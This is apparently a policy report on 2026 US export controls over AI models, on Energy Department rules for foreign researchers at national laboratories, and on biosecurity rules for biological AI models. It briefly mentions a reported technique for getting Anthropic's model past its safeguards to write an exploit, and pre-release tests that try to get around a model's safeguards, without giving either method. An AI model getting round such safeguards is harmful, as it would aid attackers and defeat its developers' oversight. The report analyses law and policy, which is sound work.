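The evidence that prompted the order was a much weaker reason for it than this general concern. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic ran the same tasks on older and less capable models, and that every model it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit demonstration. If that is right, the order did not keep foreign hackers from getting anything in the Amazon report, because they could already get it from a Chinese model.

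Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. The tests also covered only the reported technique, and someone might later have found a worse one. The company accepts that it probably cannot make any model immune to such bypasses. This is the best argument for the government's caution, but it applied equally on July 1, when the public regained access to Fable.

The change in between was a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, a drawback Anthropic acknowledges. Scientists write a lot of software, so the filter probably affected the laboratories for longer than the order did.

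### Is a model "technology", and is using it an export?

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. Section 4817, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) lets BIS tell a company that certain exports need a license because of an unacceptable risk that they will reach military intelligence services in China, Russia or certain other countries.

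Such a notice is called an "is informed" letter. Commerce has often sent these letters privately to chip companies about particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Lutnick's letter covered every foreign person in the world, though section 744.22 is about a short list of countries. Commerce could reply that a company that can't identify its users can't keep Chinese intelligence officers out while letting Canadians in. This is a reasonable argument for better identity checks, but a less convincing one for barring a Canadian whom the company has already identified.

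A more basic problem is that the EAR's definition of technology covers only information needed for a particular item. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick did not identify an item that Fable was needed for. The definition includes the word "models", but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier. Weights are an easier case than access to a model. Whoever has the weights file has the working model, so giving it to a foreign engineer is probably a release of technology.

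A user who sends a prompt to an AI model receives only an answer. BIS had long advised that selling computing power over the internet is not an export, because the seller "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). BIS's similar opinions on cloud software, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, were still on its website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

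Commerce's best reply is probably distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers of doing this. In response, Harvard Law Review's essay compares models to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from a working program, but the deemed export rule still doesn't cover the program. The comparison is fair for a chemist who asks a few hundred questions but weaker for an organized campaign of millions, which might reproduce much of what made the model valuable. Even so, Commerce could have restricted bulk querying without cutting off the chemist.

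The same essay suggests that the EAR might not have applied to Anthropic at all, because the regulations exclude software that is already widely available. This seems wrong for Fable, which the public could use but could not download or pass on.

Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly approach, in which BIS would identify the technical features that make a model dangerous and publish a temporary entry covering all models that have them. Developers could then check a model against that entry before releasing it, and laboratories could do so before building a project around one.

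### The lawsuit, the bill and the November rule

Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company with developers in Canada, had built its product on Fable. On June 23, it sued the government in Washington to have the order thrown out. According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, the company argued that no export classification covers a model that runs in the cloud. It also argued that Fable and its answers are "informational materials", which Congress has protected from the president's emergency economic powers. The second argument looks weaker because Lutnick relied on a different statute with no such protection.

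Legion regained access to Fable a week later, along with everybody else. The withdrawal ended most of what Legion wanted the court to stop, so its suit may end without a ruling on whether access to a model is an export.

Congress could settle the question with the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The bill would let BIS require licenses when foreign persons access controlled items over a network. Its main target is Chinese companies that rent American chips, but it might also change how BIS sees its powers over AI models, according to IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*. As of mid-November it had not become law.

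The definition of remote access in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* could matter a good deal to laboratories. It covers a foreign person who uses a network to reach an item at another location, which seems to include a French physicist in Illinois who queries a model in Virginia. The bill would not itself require a license for such access, but it would let BIS require one.

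The bill is awkward for the government's position in June because BIS had urged Congress to pass it, apparently thinking it needed the extra power. In November 2026, BIS regulated remote access without waiting for Congress. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to a foreign data center if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. That amount equals about 760 high-end chips by the conversion Perkins Coie used for the 2025 rule.

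This rule has a firmer legal basis than the June letter because it mostly regulates chips, and sending a chip abroad is clearly an export, but WilmerHale doubts that BIS has authority for every part of it. The rule applies to hardware sent to or moved within foreign countries, so it does not restrict who may log in to a laboratory's machine in Tennessee. It also does not settle whether a foreign scientist who gets an answer from an American model has received an export.

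### What such an order means for a laboratory

No national laboratory appears to have published an account of work lost in June. The documented disruption was at companies such as Legion, and at Anthropic, whose foreign employees lost access to the company's own product. The harm to laboratories was probably small, because Fable had been out for only three days and Anthropic's older models stayed available. Laboratories that use Claude through Amazon or Google would also have lost Fable, because Anthropic had to switch it off on those services.

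An order that lasted for months would be much harder to tolerate, especially if the company could tell its users apart by nationality. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the episode to say it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. Greenberg Traurig says in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that customers also need to consider checking the nationality of their own AI users.

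A laboratory already knows the nationality of everyone with a badge, which gives it an advantage over most companies in restricting access by nationality. But if its AI portal sends all prompts to the vendor through a single account, the vendor can't tell which users are foreign nationals. The laboratory would have to connect the portal to its personnel records and block certain models for users of certain nationalities. AI agents make this harder because a citizen might start an agent in a shared code repository and a foreign colleague might give it the next instruction an hour later. The colleague is then using the model, even if the agent is running under the citizen's account.

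Such a ban would also be easy to get around within a single team. Lutnick's letter restricted the models and did not mention individual answers, so a foreign scientist could apparently ask a colleague who is a citizen to type a question and then read the reply, as long as the reply contained no controlled technology. The ban would slow the team's work while withholding little information from its members.

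The June 26 exemption also fits laboratories badly. It covered the "foreign national employees" of approved organizations, which would include staff scientists at a laboratory on the list. But many researchers at the laboratories work for other institutions. A doctoral student visiting from a German university to use an x-ray source, for example, would have needed a license unless the university was also on the list.

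A laboratory can guard against losing access to a model by testing a replacement in advance, preferably an open-weight model that runs on its own computers. A team that depends on an online model should also save its prompts and outputs, in case it has to repeat the work after the model becomes unavailable.

### Company models and laboratory models

In June, Commerce dealt with the company that ran the models, and the models' users had no say. A laboratory that trains its own model is the exporter, and its foreign team members may handle the weights every day.

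| Model | Who would need the license | What a foreign colleague receives | Commerce's legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's model, used online | The company | Answers | Weak, because access may not be an export |
| A company's weights on a laboratory's computer | Whoever gives a foreign person the weights | Answers, or the weights themselves if the colleague helps run the system | Much stronger for the weights than for the answers |
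| A model that the laboratory trains and keeps private | The laboratory | Often the weights, code and data | Strong, if the weights count as technology or software under the EAR |
| A model that the laboratory publishes without limits on sharing | Normally nobody | Everything that the laboratory published | Very weak, because published material is generally outside the EAR |

An "is informed" letter can apply only to items subject to the EAR. Once the Energy Department releases Genesis-Science-1 on terms that let anyone pass it on, Commerce would have great difficulty covering it with a letter like the one from June.

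The government has less need of such letters for its own laboratories because the Energy Department can refuse to approve a release. The government had no contract that let it do the same for Fable. But a refusal can end a laboratory model's protection as fundamental research, which causes licensing problems for foreign members of the team.

Models that combine a company's weights with a laboratory's data are the hardest to manage. If a laboratory fine-tunes a company's closed model on its own reactor simulations, Commerce might restrict the original weights, while the Energy Department's Part 810 rules restrict the reactor technology that the laboratory added. A license for one would not cover the other. If the laboratory starts from an open-weight model instead, it only has to consider the controls on its own data.

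### How much time does a control buy?

A control on a closed model can delay access to its abilities only until somebody offers a similar model for download. Estimates of this gap in 2026 vary:

| Estimate | Date | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, Commerce's AI testing center | May | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the leading models | About 8 months |
| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2 and a US model of similar ability | About 6 months |
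| Epoch AI, a research group | October | Open-weight and closed models in cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher | December | Kimi K3.1 Pro and the best public closed models, overall | About 3 months |

The National Law Review gives the two CAISI figures. Epoch AI published its estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). Raschka calculated his estimate in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) from benchmark scores. He put the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind.

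The eight-month and three-month figures come from different comparisons, so they do not show that the gap shrank. Raschka also counted only models that the public can use. If the government keeps a stronger model off the market, his comparison excludes that model and understates the gap.

Epoch AI's figure is the most relevant to Fable because the government was worried about hacking. If it holds, an open-weight model should match Fable's cybersecurity abilities between about December 9, 2026 and January 9, 2027. The 18 days of controls took up less than a tenth of the time open-weight models are expected to need to catch up.

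A control that delays access to a model by only a few weeks can still be useful if defenders use the time to fix software, because the flaws they fix will stay fixed when a comparable open-weight model is released. This is the best argument for a short control. It applies less well to general scientific ability, because chemistry has no equivalent of a software fix, and a three-month delay would mostly postpone other people's research.

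Export controls may widen or narrow the gap between American and Chinese models. If Chinese developers improve their models partly by distilling American ones, cutting off their access should slow them down. But barring all foreigners from American models gives customers abroad a reason to move to Chinese ones, whose developers then gain users and income.

These estimates are a poor guide to a model trained on data that only one laboratory has. Other developers caught up with leading chatbots because they could collect similar text and buy similar chips. They can't easily repeat decades of nuclear measurements, so keeping the weights of a model trained on those measurements private might preserve a lead for years. A model trained on published papers would probably lose its lead in months. Before restricting a model, a laboratory should estimate how long an outsider would need to assemble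 equivalent data.

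## Foreign researchers' access to the laboratories

The Department of Energy requires approval before a foreign researcher can enter a laboratory or use its computers, even when the work is unclassified and no export rule applies. An export license allows the laboratory to share a controlled item with the researcher, but does not replace this approval. Some senators think these approvals don't protect the Genesis Mission well enough, and want to bar most Chinese nationals from all 17 laboratories.

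### Getting approval

The Department of Energy's *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (2026), known as Order 142.3C, contains the rules for foreign researchers' access. It replaced Order 142.3B on March 31, 2026, but contractors follow the old version until the department changes their contracts. Fermilab's contract switched to the new version on April 2.

The order applies to everyone without US citizenship, including green-card holders, whom export rules treat like citizens. Someone counts as a national of a "country of risk" if he or she was born there, is a citizen, or works for or represents an organization based there. The department's countries of risk are China, Russia, Iran, Belarus and North Korea. The order therefore treats a Canadian citizen born in Shanghai as Chinese, although the Commerce Department's export rules treat that person as Canadian. If a person has ties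 to several countries, the strictest category applies.

| The person's ties | When the background check must finish | Longest approval |
|---|---|---|
| A country of risk or a state sponsor of terrorism | Before access begins | 2 years |
| Another country on the department's sensitive list | Before access begins, except for most users of the open user facilities | 2 years |
| Any other country | No check for ordinary subjects in ordinary areas | 4 years |

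A laboratory employee acts as host and takes responsibility for the visitor. The access request must state what information or technology the person will use, where, why, for how long, and which department program will benefit. People with ties to a country of risk or a state sponsor of terrorism also fill in a questionnaire. They list ten years of jobs, all their published papers and co-authors, and the journals they have reviewed for. They must disclose any money from a country-of-risk government in the past seven years, any service in its military or intelligence agencies, and any close relatives who work for that government. Other researchers provide a CV.

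For the background check, called an "indices check", the department's counterintelligence office asks other US agencies whether they have information about the person. Counterintelligence officers then advise the approving official, who must be a US citizen and often works for the laboratory. Under the order these officers have no veto, but if the official disagrees with them, the decision goes to the head of the local field office and can go as far as an Under Secretary. They may have more influence in practice, since Berkeley Lab (2026) tells staff that the local counterintelligence office gives the final sign-off.

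An indices check can find only what some agency already knows. It should catch a person with a record of working for a foreign military, but a 26-year-old with no record will pass, even if someone in their home country later puts pressure on them. The department relies partly on hosts to notice such problems, so the order requires hosts to understand the visitor's work and not to take on too many visitors. Nationals of countries of risk may not host people from any country on the sensitive list.

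Vetting foreign researchers now takes longer. Jefferson Lab (2025) told staff in December that the vetting period for people from countries of risk and state sponsors of terrorism had grown from seven days to 45, and that vetting now had to finish before they arrived. Berkeley Lab asks for 60 days and says reviews take nearly all of that time. Each visit needs its own approval, and approval at one laboratory does not carry over to another. A group may wait two months to interview a candidate from a sensitive country in person, while a company could hire the same person in two weeks.

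The order's main exemption from approval is for information that is already public, or that scientists have documented they will publish and share broadly, as long as it is not on a sensitive subject. Public information is exempt because it is already available to everyone, according to the Department of Energy's *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*. A Chinese physicist can download a published dataset from Berkeley without approval, but needs approval to enter the building where Berkeley produced it.

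### The risk matrix

Officials also check each request against the Department of Energy's *Science & Technology (S&T) Risk Matrix* (2026), a list of sensitive research topics. The list is meant to protect valuable research that neither classification nor export controls cover, and for access decisions it applies only to countries of risk. The current version took effect in April 2026 and covers quantum technology, supercomputing, AI, batteries, biotechnology and particle accelerators.

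The matrix gives each topic a color. Green topics need no extra protection, and yellow topics are on a watch list. A request involving a red topic goes forward only if the head of the local field office agrees to pursue it. The laboratory then has to explain how the access would benefit the United States, counterintelligence staff carry out a deeper check, and an Under Secretary or a delegate decides.

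The version on the department's website omits the red topics. Berkeley Lab's *Research Data Security* says that most of the laboratory's research is not restricted and refers scientists who are unsure about their own work to their division director. Withholding the list makes sense if the topics would show competitors where the United States is ahead. But without it, foreign applicants can't tell in advance which projects to avoid.

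AI was the priority of the 2025 revision. The matrix gives most AI work the color of the scientific field in which people will apply it. A "surrogate model", which learns to imitate a simulation using less computation, is yellow if the simulation is yellow. Generative models whose output would be yellow and datasets derived from yellow data are also yellow. An AI agent stays green only if all of its tasks are in green fields. This is close to the inheritance rule that published classification guidance lacks. It works better for the matrix than it would for classification because a wrong color adds some paperwork to a project, whereas wrongly classifying a model can restrict access to it for decades.

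The approach suits a model built for one purpose. A model meant to help with every science will touch some yellow or red field, and the strictest color would seem to apply to all of it. Other AI entries depend on whether staff expect a new method to improve training or cut its cost by "an order of magnitude", which is hard to judge before anyone has tried the method.

A project's color can change as the project succeeds. In the battery section, basic understanding is green, and small test cells that perform about as well as the best available technology are yellow. The section gives two different tests for red. Under one, a mature technology turns red when it beats the best available in at least one respect. The other restricts work earlier, when the technology is getting close to the best available but has not yet caught up. Under either test, projects are supposed to plan how staff from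 countries of risk could move elsewhere, so a Chinese postdoctoral researcher may have to leave a project because of its progress.

### Supercomputer accounts and talent programs

Remote access counts as access under Order 142.3C, so a foreign scientist needs approval to use a laboratory's supercomputer from abroad. For a Chinese national, the indices check must finish before the account opens. Berkeley Lab says its treatment of people off site depends on the systems and information they use.

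The order exempts people who do research under a user agreement at an open user facility from the matrix review, even for a red topic, although the other checks still apply. These facilities include the large open supercomputers at Argonne, Oak Ridge and Berkeley. If Argonne hired a Chinese national to work on a restricted AI method, an Under Secretary would have to approve, but a Chinese national at an American university could apparently run the same method on Argonne's supercomputer without that approval.

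Exempting computing time from the matrix review is defensible because users normally bring their own code and data, so the laboratory gives them use of a computer without showing them its research. The argument is weaker if the same account also opens the laboratory's unpublished models or datasets, as accounts on the Genesis platform may. The department could keep the exception for computing time and require the review for access to any unpublished material the laboratory provides.

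A laboratory also learns little from a background check about what a user will do after the account opens. The user might share the password or copy far more data than the project needs. The laboratory can see this in its logs, which are probably a better safeguard for remote accounts than a form the user filled in two years earlier.

Separate rules cover foreign talent programs, which recruit scientists to work for another country. Some programs let a scientist keep an American job while being paid abroad, and some tell participants not to disclose the arrangement. Department Order 486.1A bars laboratory employees from joining programs run by countries of risk. The definition of a talent program covers recruits of any citizenship, so unlike a ban on Chinese nationals, the order applies to an American who secretly accepts a laboratory post in China. Foreign applicants answer a question about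 past membership on the questionnaire, and a "yes" doesn't automatically lead to a refusal.

### The existing ban at the weapons laboratories

Section 3112(c) of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025 bars citizens and agents of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran from the nonpublic areas of Los Alamos, Livermore, Sandia, nuclear weapons factories, and sites that support the Navy's nuclear propulsion. The Secretary of Energy or the head of NNSA can waive the ban for one person at a time, but must certify to Congress's defense committees that the visit is in the national security interest.

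This law applies according to citizenship, so the Canadian born in Shanghai may still enter Los Alamos if the laboratory approves the request under the stricter rules for Chinese nationals. The ban covers admission to facilities, and the order does not specify whether logging in to an unclassified Livermore computer from outside would count.

The Washington Times (2025) reported that the following year's defense bill would keep nationals of the same four countries out of "Energy facilities except for public locations". The change was probably narrower than this wording, which seems to cover all 17 laboratories. The department's order of March 2026 still applies the absolute ban only to the weapons laboratories and related sites, and in August 2026 Berkeley was still explaining how people from countries of risk could get in.

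### How many Chinese nationals have access?

The most recent figures come from a letter that Senators Mike Lee and Tom Cotton sent to Energy Secretary Chris Wright in June 2026. Citing the department's data, the Office of Senator Mike Lee's *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs* gives these numbers for Chinese nationals in fiscal 2025:

- about 1,900 short visits
- about 1,300 long research assignments
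- about 2,100 jobs
- more than 5,000 uses of user facilities, in person or remotely

These figures add up to more than 10,300, but that total can count the same person more than once. A Chinese chemist who gave a talk at Argonne in October, started a job there in March, and ran four experiments remotely on Berkeley's x-ray source that summer could be counted six times. Berkeley files each visit separately, so a regular visitor may be counted many times under visits alone.

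The letter also leaves unclear who counts as Chinese. Under the department's definition, the figures could include people born in China who hold another citizenship, and the letter does not state whether they include permanent residents. An earlier letter reported that about 3,200 Chinese nationals were approved in fiscal 2024, excluding permanent residents. The visits and assignments for 2025 also add up to 3,200, so the earlier figure may also have counted approvals rather than people.

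The jobs figure is probably the closest to a count of individuals, because few people hold two laboratory jobs at once. ANI, citing The Epoch Times, reports that a House investigation found 2,000 Chinese citizens working in the laboratories by 2025, which roughly matches the jobs figure. The Senate Intelligence Committee put the number of foreign citizens with access at about 40,000, according to *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (Kredo, 2026).

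### The case for a ban

In January 2026, eleven Republican senators asked Wright to deny Chinese nationals access to every laboratory's sites, information and technology. They argue in their letter (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton, Senators to Wright*, 2026) that the Genesis Mission exists to beat China in AI and that Chinese access defeats its purpose. The senators think better vetting cannot solve the problem. They say the department has too few counterintelligence staff for the number of applicants, that China hides people's links to the Communist Party, and that Beijing can force even honest scientists to hand over what they have learned.

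A shortage of staff is a reason to hire more or admit fewer people, but does not by itself justify a ban. The argument about coercion is much stronger, because no background check can predict coercion. A loyal scientist may still have parents in Wuhan who could be threatened. But the same is true of many permanent residents and naturalized Americans, whom the proposed legislation exempts. In their June letter, the senators rely on China's National Intelligence Law, which they say obliges all Chinese citizens to cooperate wherever they live. This makes citizenship seem a clearer dividing line than it is, since threats to a family work without any legal obligation.

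The House investigation, published in December 2025, is the main evidence on joint research. It found more than 4,000 papers that US-funded researchers had written with Chinese institutions, some in sensitive fields such as quantum technology and AI. Roughly half involved Chinese organizations tied to the military or the defense industry. Those papers deserve attention because an American scientist who explains a method to a colleague at a military university helps that university even if the method is not secret.

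The total of 4,000 joint papers is much weaker evidence. The department also funds university research, so many of these papers may not involve a laboratory. A particle physics paper with a thousand authors counts as a joint paper if one of them works in Beijing. Anyone can read a published paper, so any harm would have come from what the co-authors taught one another during the work, which could have helped either side. Measuring that harm would require reading the papers and finding out what the Chinese authors could do afterwards that they couldn't do before.

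In its 2022 report *The Los Alamos Club*, the American security intelligence company Strider Technologies traced 162 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos and then gone to work in China between 1987 and 2021. Fifteen had been permanent staff, and 13 of those had joined Chinese talent programs. Strider linked some of the returnees to Chinese research on hypersonic missiles, warheads that penetrate deep into the ground, and quieter submarines.

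The report is the best public evidence that people trained at a national laboratory have helped a foreign military, but it is hard to know how much they helped. On average, fewer than five a year returned to China, the report doesn't compare them with scientists who trained elsewhere, and China might have developed the same weapons a little later without them. One of the permanent staff had held a Q clearance, which normally requires US citizenship, so a ban on Chinese nationals would probably not have stopped that person. Congress has since closed Los Alamos to Chinese citizens anyway. The report is weaker evidence for closing Fermilab to them than for closing Los Alamos.

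### The GATE Act

The proposed ban is the Guarding American Technology from Exploitation (GATE) Act. Cotton and five co-sponsors introduced the Senate version in March 2025, according to the U.S. Senate's *Us Congress Senate Bill SB929* (2025). The bill would bar nationals of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba from visiting or working at any national laboratory and end the access of those already there, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit National Laboratories from admitting certain foreign nationals*. U.S. citizens and permanent residents would be exempt. The bill would apply to remote accounts because it covers information and technology as well as premises.

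The bill's list of countries adds Cuba to the department's own countries of risk and leaves out Belarus. Belarus is a close military ally of Russia, and Cuba has no comparable technology program, so these differences are hard to explain by the threat each country poses to AI research.

Democrats on the Senate energy committee were blocking the bill as of June 2026, according to the Office of Senator Mike Lee. On August 13, Representative Pat Harrigan introduced a House version, which Kredo reported the next day as a ban on citizens of five countries. It would allow exceptions with clearance from the Energy Department and the FBI, and would require Congress to be notified of each one within 30 days. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) lists one Republican sponsor and, as the last action, the bill's referral to the House Science Committee.

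Another House bill, the No Hostile ONLOOKERS Act, would restrict funding instead of banning access. It was introduced on July 13, according to AIP's *No Hostile ONLOOKERS Act of 2026* (2026). The Office of Rep. Claudia Tenney says it would stop intelligence agencies from paying for research at laboratories that admit people from hostile countries without suitable protections. A laboratory with little intelligence funding could ignore the bill, but one with a lot might stop admitting people from those countries even if the law allowed it.

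### What a ban would cost

The laboratories would lose staff first. If most of the 2,100 jobs belong to people without green cards, a ban that took effect on enactment would remove them all at once, in the middle of their projects. American science relies heavily on researchers from abroad. According to the National Science Foundation, about 43% of scientists and engineers with doctorates in the United States were born abroad, and most Chinese students who earn an American doctorate are still in the country five years later. Postdoctoral jobs at the laboratories help keep them there. Some of the people a ban pushed out would take their skills to China, which is what the ban is meant to prevent.

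Chinese partners would be less willing to give American scientists access to their facilities if the laboratories excluded Chinese researchers. American physicists needed Chinese reactors for the Daya Bay experiment, which they and Chinese physicists ran from 2011 beside a nuclear power plant in southern China. Berkeley and Brookhaven led the American side. In 2012 the experiment measured a property of neutrinos that physicists had sought for years.

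The best evidence on how security campaigns affect scientists comes from the China Initiative, the Justice Department's 2018–2022 program against economic espionage. In 2021, *MIT Technology Review* counted 77 cases against 148 people, nearly 90% of them of Chinese heritage. Many of the cases against academics involved undisclosed ties to China and no charge of stealing secrets.

Jenny Lee and Xiaojie Li of the University of Arizona surveyed 1,949 scientists at American universities in 2021. About 51% of those of Chinese descent felt considerable fear or anxiety about government surveillance, compared with 12% of the others. In *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 university scientists of Chinese origin. Among them, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Of those who had received federal grants, 45% now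 avoided applying for them.

Frightened scientists may have been more likely to answer these surveys, and scientists who consider leaving do not necessarily leave. The pandemic and a rise in anti-Asian hostility came at the same time, so prosecutors did not cause all of the fear. *The Impact of U.S.–China Tensions on U.S. Science* (2024), by Ruixue Jia and colleagues, avoids some of these problems by using publication data. It covers more than 113,000 scientists and a related set of investigations by the National Institutes of Health, which began in 2018. After the investigations began, scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues became less productive than similar scientists who had worked with other foreign colleagues. The comparison removes the effects of trends common to all international research, but not those of China's strict lockdowns.

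These studies are about universities, where there was no ban. A ban at the laboratories would be clearer than the China Initiative because people would know whether it applied to them. Chinese-born Americans would still see that their employer considers people like them a risk. The exemption for citizens would protect their jobs, but some might be less willing to apply for jobs there.

How much a ban would improve security depends on the work. Much of what open laboratories do appears in journals within a year or two, so keeping a Chinese astronomer out of Berkeley mainly delays that person's access to the results. The Genesis Mission also plans to release some models for anyone to download, including people in China. A ban would protect unpublished work, such as training data, failed experiments and the practical skill of making a large model work. These are worth protecting, and the risk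 matrix already protects them project by project. Closing its exception for users who can open unpublished laboratory models would address the senators' concern about Genesis more precisely than a ban would.

Counts of visits measure how many people had an opportunity to take something, not how many did. The department has better data in its tracking system, which records whether officials denied each request. The order also requires a new review when damaging information about an approved person turns up. If the department published how often it refuses or revokes access, by country and type of work, Congress could see whether the checks are catching anyone.

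## Biological data and models

Controls built for nuclear work fit biology poorly. Vetting foreign researchers protects information that only a laboratory has, but most data on pathogens are already public. The Atomic Energy Act makes nuclear weapons information secret from its creation, and a weapon design is useless without plutonium or enriched uranium, which few countries can make. No statute automatically classifies discoveries about viruses. Officials can choose to classify a government study of biological defense, but most university findings stay open.

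A model that predicts how a virus is likely to change could help people design next year's vaccine, or help someone who wants to make the virus more dangerous. Withholding a model of weapon parts does very little harm to civilian science, but if a good virus model is withheld, the response to the next outbreak may be slower.

In *The time window before biological AI spreads* (2026), Benjamin Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings note that biological oversight has relied on things an institution can see, such as grant proposals, shipments and DNA orders. A dangerous ability isn't visible in a file of model weights. They add that large collections of genomes may increase a model's abilities even when the organisms they come from are unregulated. This resembles the compilation problem in classification, but biology has no general compilation rule.

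### Listed agents and militarized agents

The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) list human, animal and plant pathogens, toxins, and their genetic elements. These entries seem to cover physical material, so a data file normally falls under these controls only if it counts as technology for developing or producing a listed agent. An unpublished production method would probably qualify, but a published genome is outside the rules.

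Another entry covers software that is designed for machines that assemble DNA and can design and build working genetic elements from digital sequences. The entry could apply to an AI model built to run such a machine in an automated laboratory.

Most of these items need no license for export to members of the Australia Group, 43 countries that coordinate controls on chemical and biological materials. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Allied Governments Favorable Treatment* (2023) removed the requirement after a year in which the bureau approved about 1,000 applications for group members and refused none. That record suggests the licenses were mostly paperwork, although having to apply may have discouraged some doubtful requests. Two toxins still need a license for every destination because of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The deemed export rule makes the same distinctions between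 countries, so a laboratory can share most unpublished work on listed agents with a British colleague without a license but needs one to share it with a Chinese colleague.

The Australia Group adds agents to its list by name. For example, members agreed to control one more toxin that acts much like toxins already on the list (Federal Register, 2024). The list will therefore lag behind models that can design new agents, though its entries for genetic elements may cover designs that use parts of listed agents.

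The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) have a separate category for militarized agents. The Department of State's *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2016) narrowed this category to particular agents modified in ways known, or reasonably expected, to increase certain properties useful in a weapon. The department refused to exempt research funded by civilian health agencies, because it thought the narrower category no longer covered ordinary civilian work. It also refused to make coverage depend on the researcher's purpose.

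The words "reasonably expected" were a concession to scientists, who had feared having to test for military properties they normally ignore. AI may weaken that concession. If a reliable model predicts that a change will increase one of these properties, a researcher who then makes the change can't easily say the result was unexpected.

### The July 2026 policy on dangerous research

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued on July 20, 2026, replaced the 2024 policy on dual-use research, which can serve both good and harmful ends. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, in which scientists make a biological agent more dangerous in ways that could seriously harm society. Research that might have this result can get funding only after an independent national panel confirms that it falls outside the ban. The policy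 covers researchers at contractor-run government laboratories, so it applies to the Energy Department's laboratories.

The lead scientist must first state in writing whether a project might qualify. If it might, the scientist and a local review body of at least five experts weigh its risks and benefits. If an agency then wants to fund the project, the scientist and the review body write a full assessment and a plan for keeping the work within the rules. The national panel is supposed to give its recommendation within 90 days. It may also audit up to a quarter of the projects whose scientists answered "no". A deliberately false answer can lead to up to five years' ineligibility for federal life-science funding.

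The ban mostly exempts purely computational research, even when scientists use a model to design new forms of biological agents. It still covers computational work that involves an "entity of concern", which means research in a country of concern or research abroad by an institution or person of concern. A laboratory therefore couldn't use federal money for a joint modeling project carried out in such a country. A foreign scientist working at Berkeley would not trigger this ban, though the Energy Department's access rules would still apply.

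If a team proposes to make an agent that a model designed, the full policy applies. Review at this stage is sensible because a design on a computer cannot infect anyone. But it works only if the people who make the agent have federal funding or work at an institution that does. A laboratory could publish a design or a model's weights, and a privately funded group could then make the agent. Excluding computational work is also hard to reconcile with the policy's own definition of serious harm, which includes an "information hazard", meaning harm that comes from knowledge itself.

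Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the policy leaves AI to an interagency group that the White House science office will convene. The group will monitor developments, but the policy gives it no power to stop a project.

Privately funded research is the larger gap. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, earlier policies had not covered it either, and President Trump's May 2025 order told the White House science office to develop a strategy for it. The July policy only encourages institutions without federal funding to adopt similar reviews, and acknowledges that a complete ban would need a new statute. Nextgov reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, asked lawmakers in June 2026 to require screening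 of online orders for synthetic DNA. Such a law would complement rules on federal funding well because it would apply however the customer's research was funded.

Under the July policy, agencies have until January 16, 2027 to issue their own guidance and change their grant terms. Until an agency has done so and the new reviews are in place, the May 2025 order's suspension of potentially dangerous research continues.

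### Can a safety test break export law?

AI companies test their models for biological dangers before release. Testers ask a model for help with different stages of making a weapon, give it longer tasks, and try to get around its safeguards. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, Lawfare, 2025) argues that these tests may violate export law. Khawam and Schnabel work at the Law Reform Institute, which ran the tests of controlled chatbot answers that Just Security described.

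Export controls complicate testing models for biological risks because many leading biosecurity experts are not American. If a model gives a dangerous answer that contains controlled information, a US tester who discusses it with a Canadian colleague in the same office may be exporting it to Canada. The testers' prompts and reports may contain controlled information too. Government authorization can take a month or more, while competition pushes companies to finish testing within weeks. A company can delay its release, use only US testers, or risk a penalty.

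How much this matters depends on which rules apply. Under the EAR, most biological technology can go to Canada, Britain and the European Union without a license, which greatly reduces the problem for the experts the article mentions. The EAR also have an exception for some foreign government agencies that work with the United States on biological defense. ITAR is a much greater obstacle because it requires authorization for almost any transfer to a foreign person, and its special exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia exclude these agents. The ITAR category is narrow, but it covers the subject testers ask about when they look for help with weapons. They also can't know before asking a question whether the answer will be controlled.

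There is less evidence that the rules have damaged testing. OpenAI told the White House in October 2025 that export controls were among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing", but companies have an interest in lighter regulation. The Lawfare article does not identify any test that a company canceled or weakened because of the rules. Still, a careful company lawyer would probably keep foreign experts out of the most sensitive tests, and outsiders would be unlikely to hear about it.

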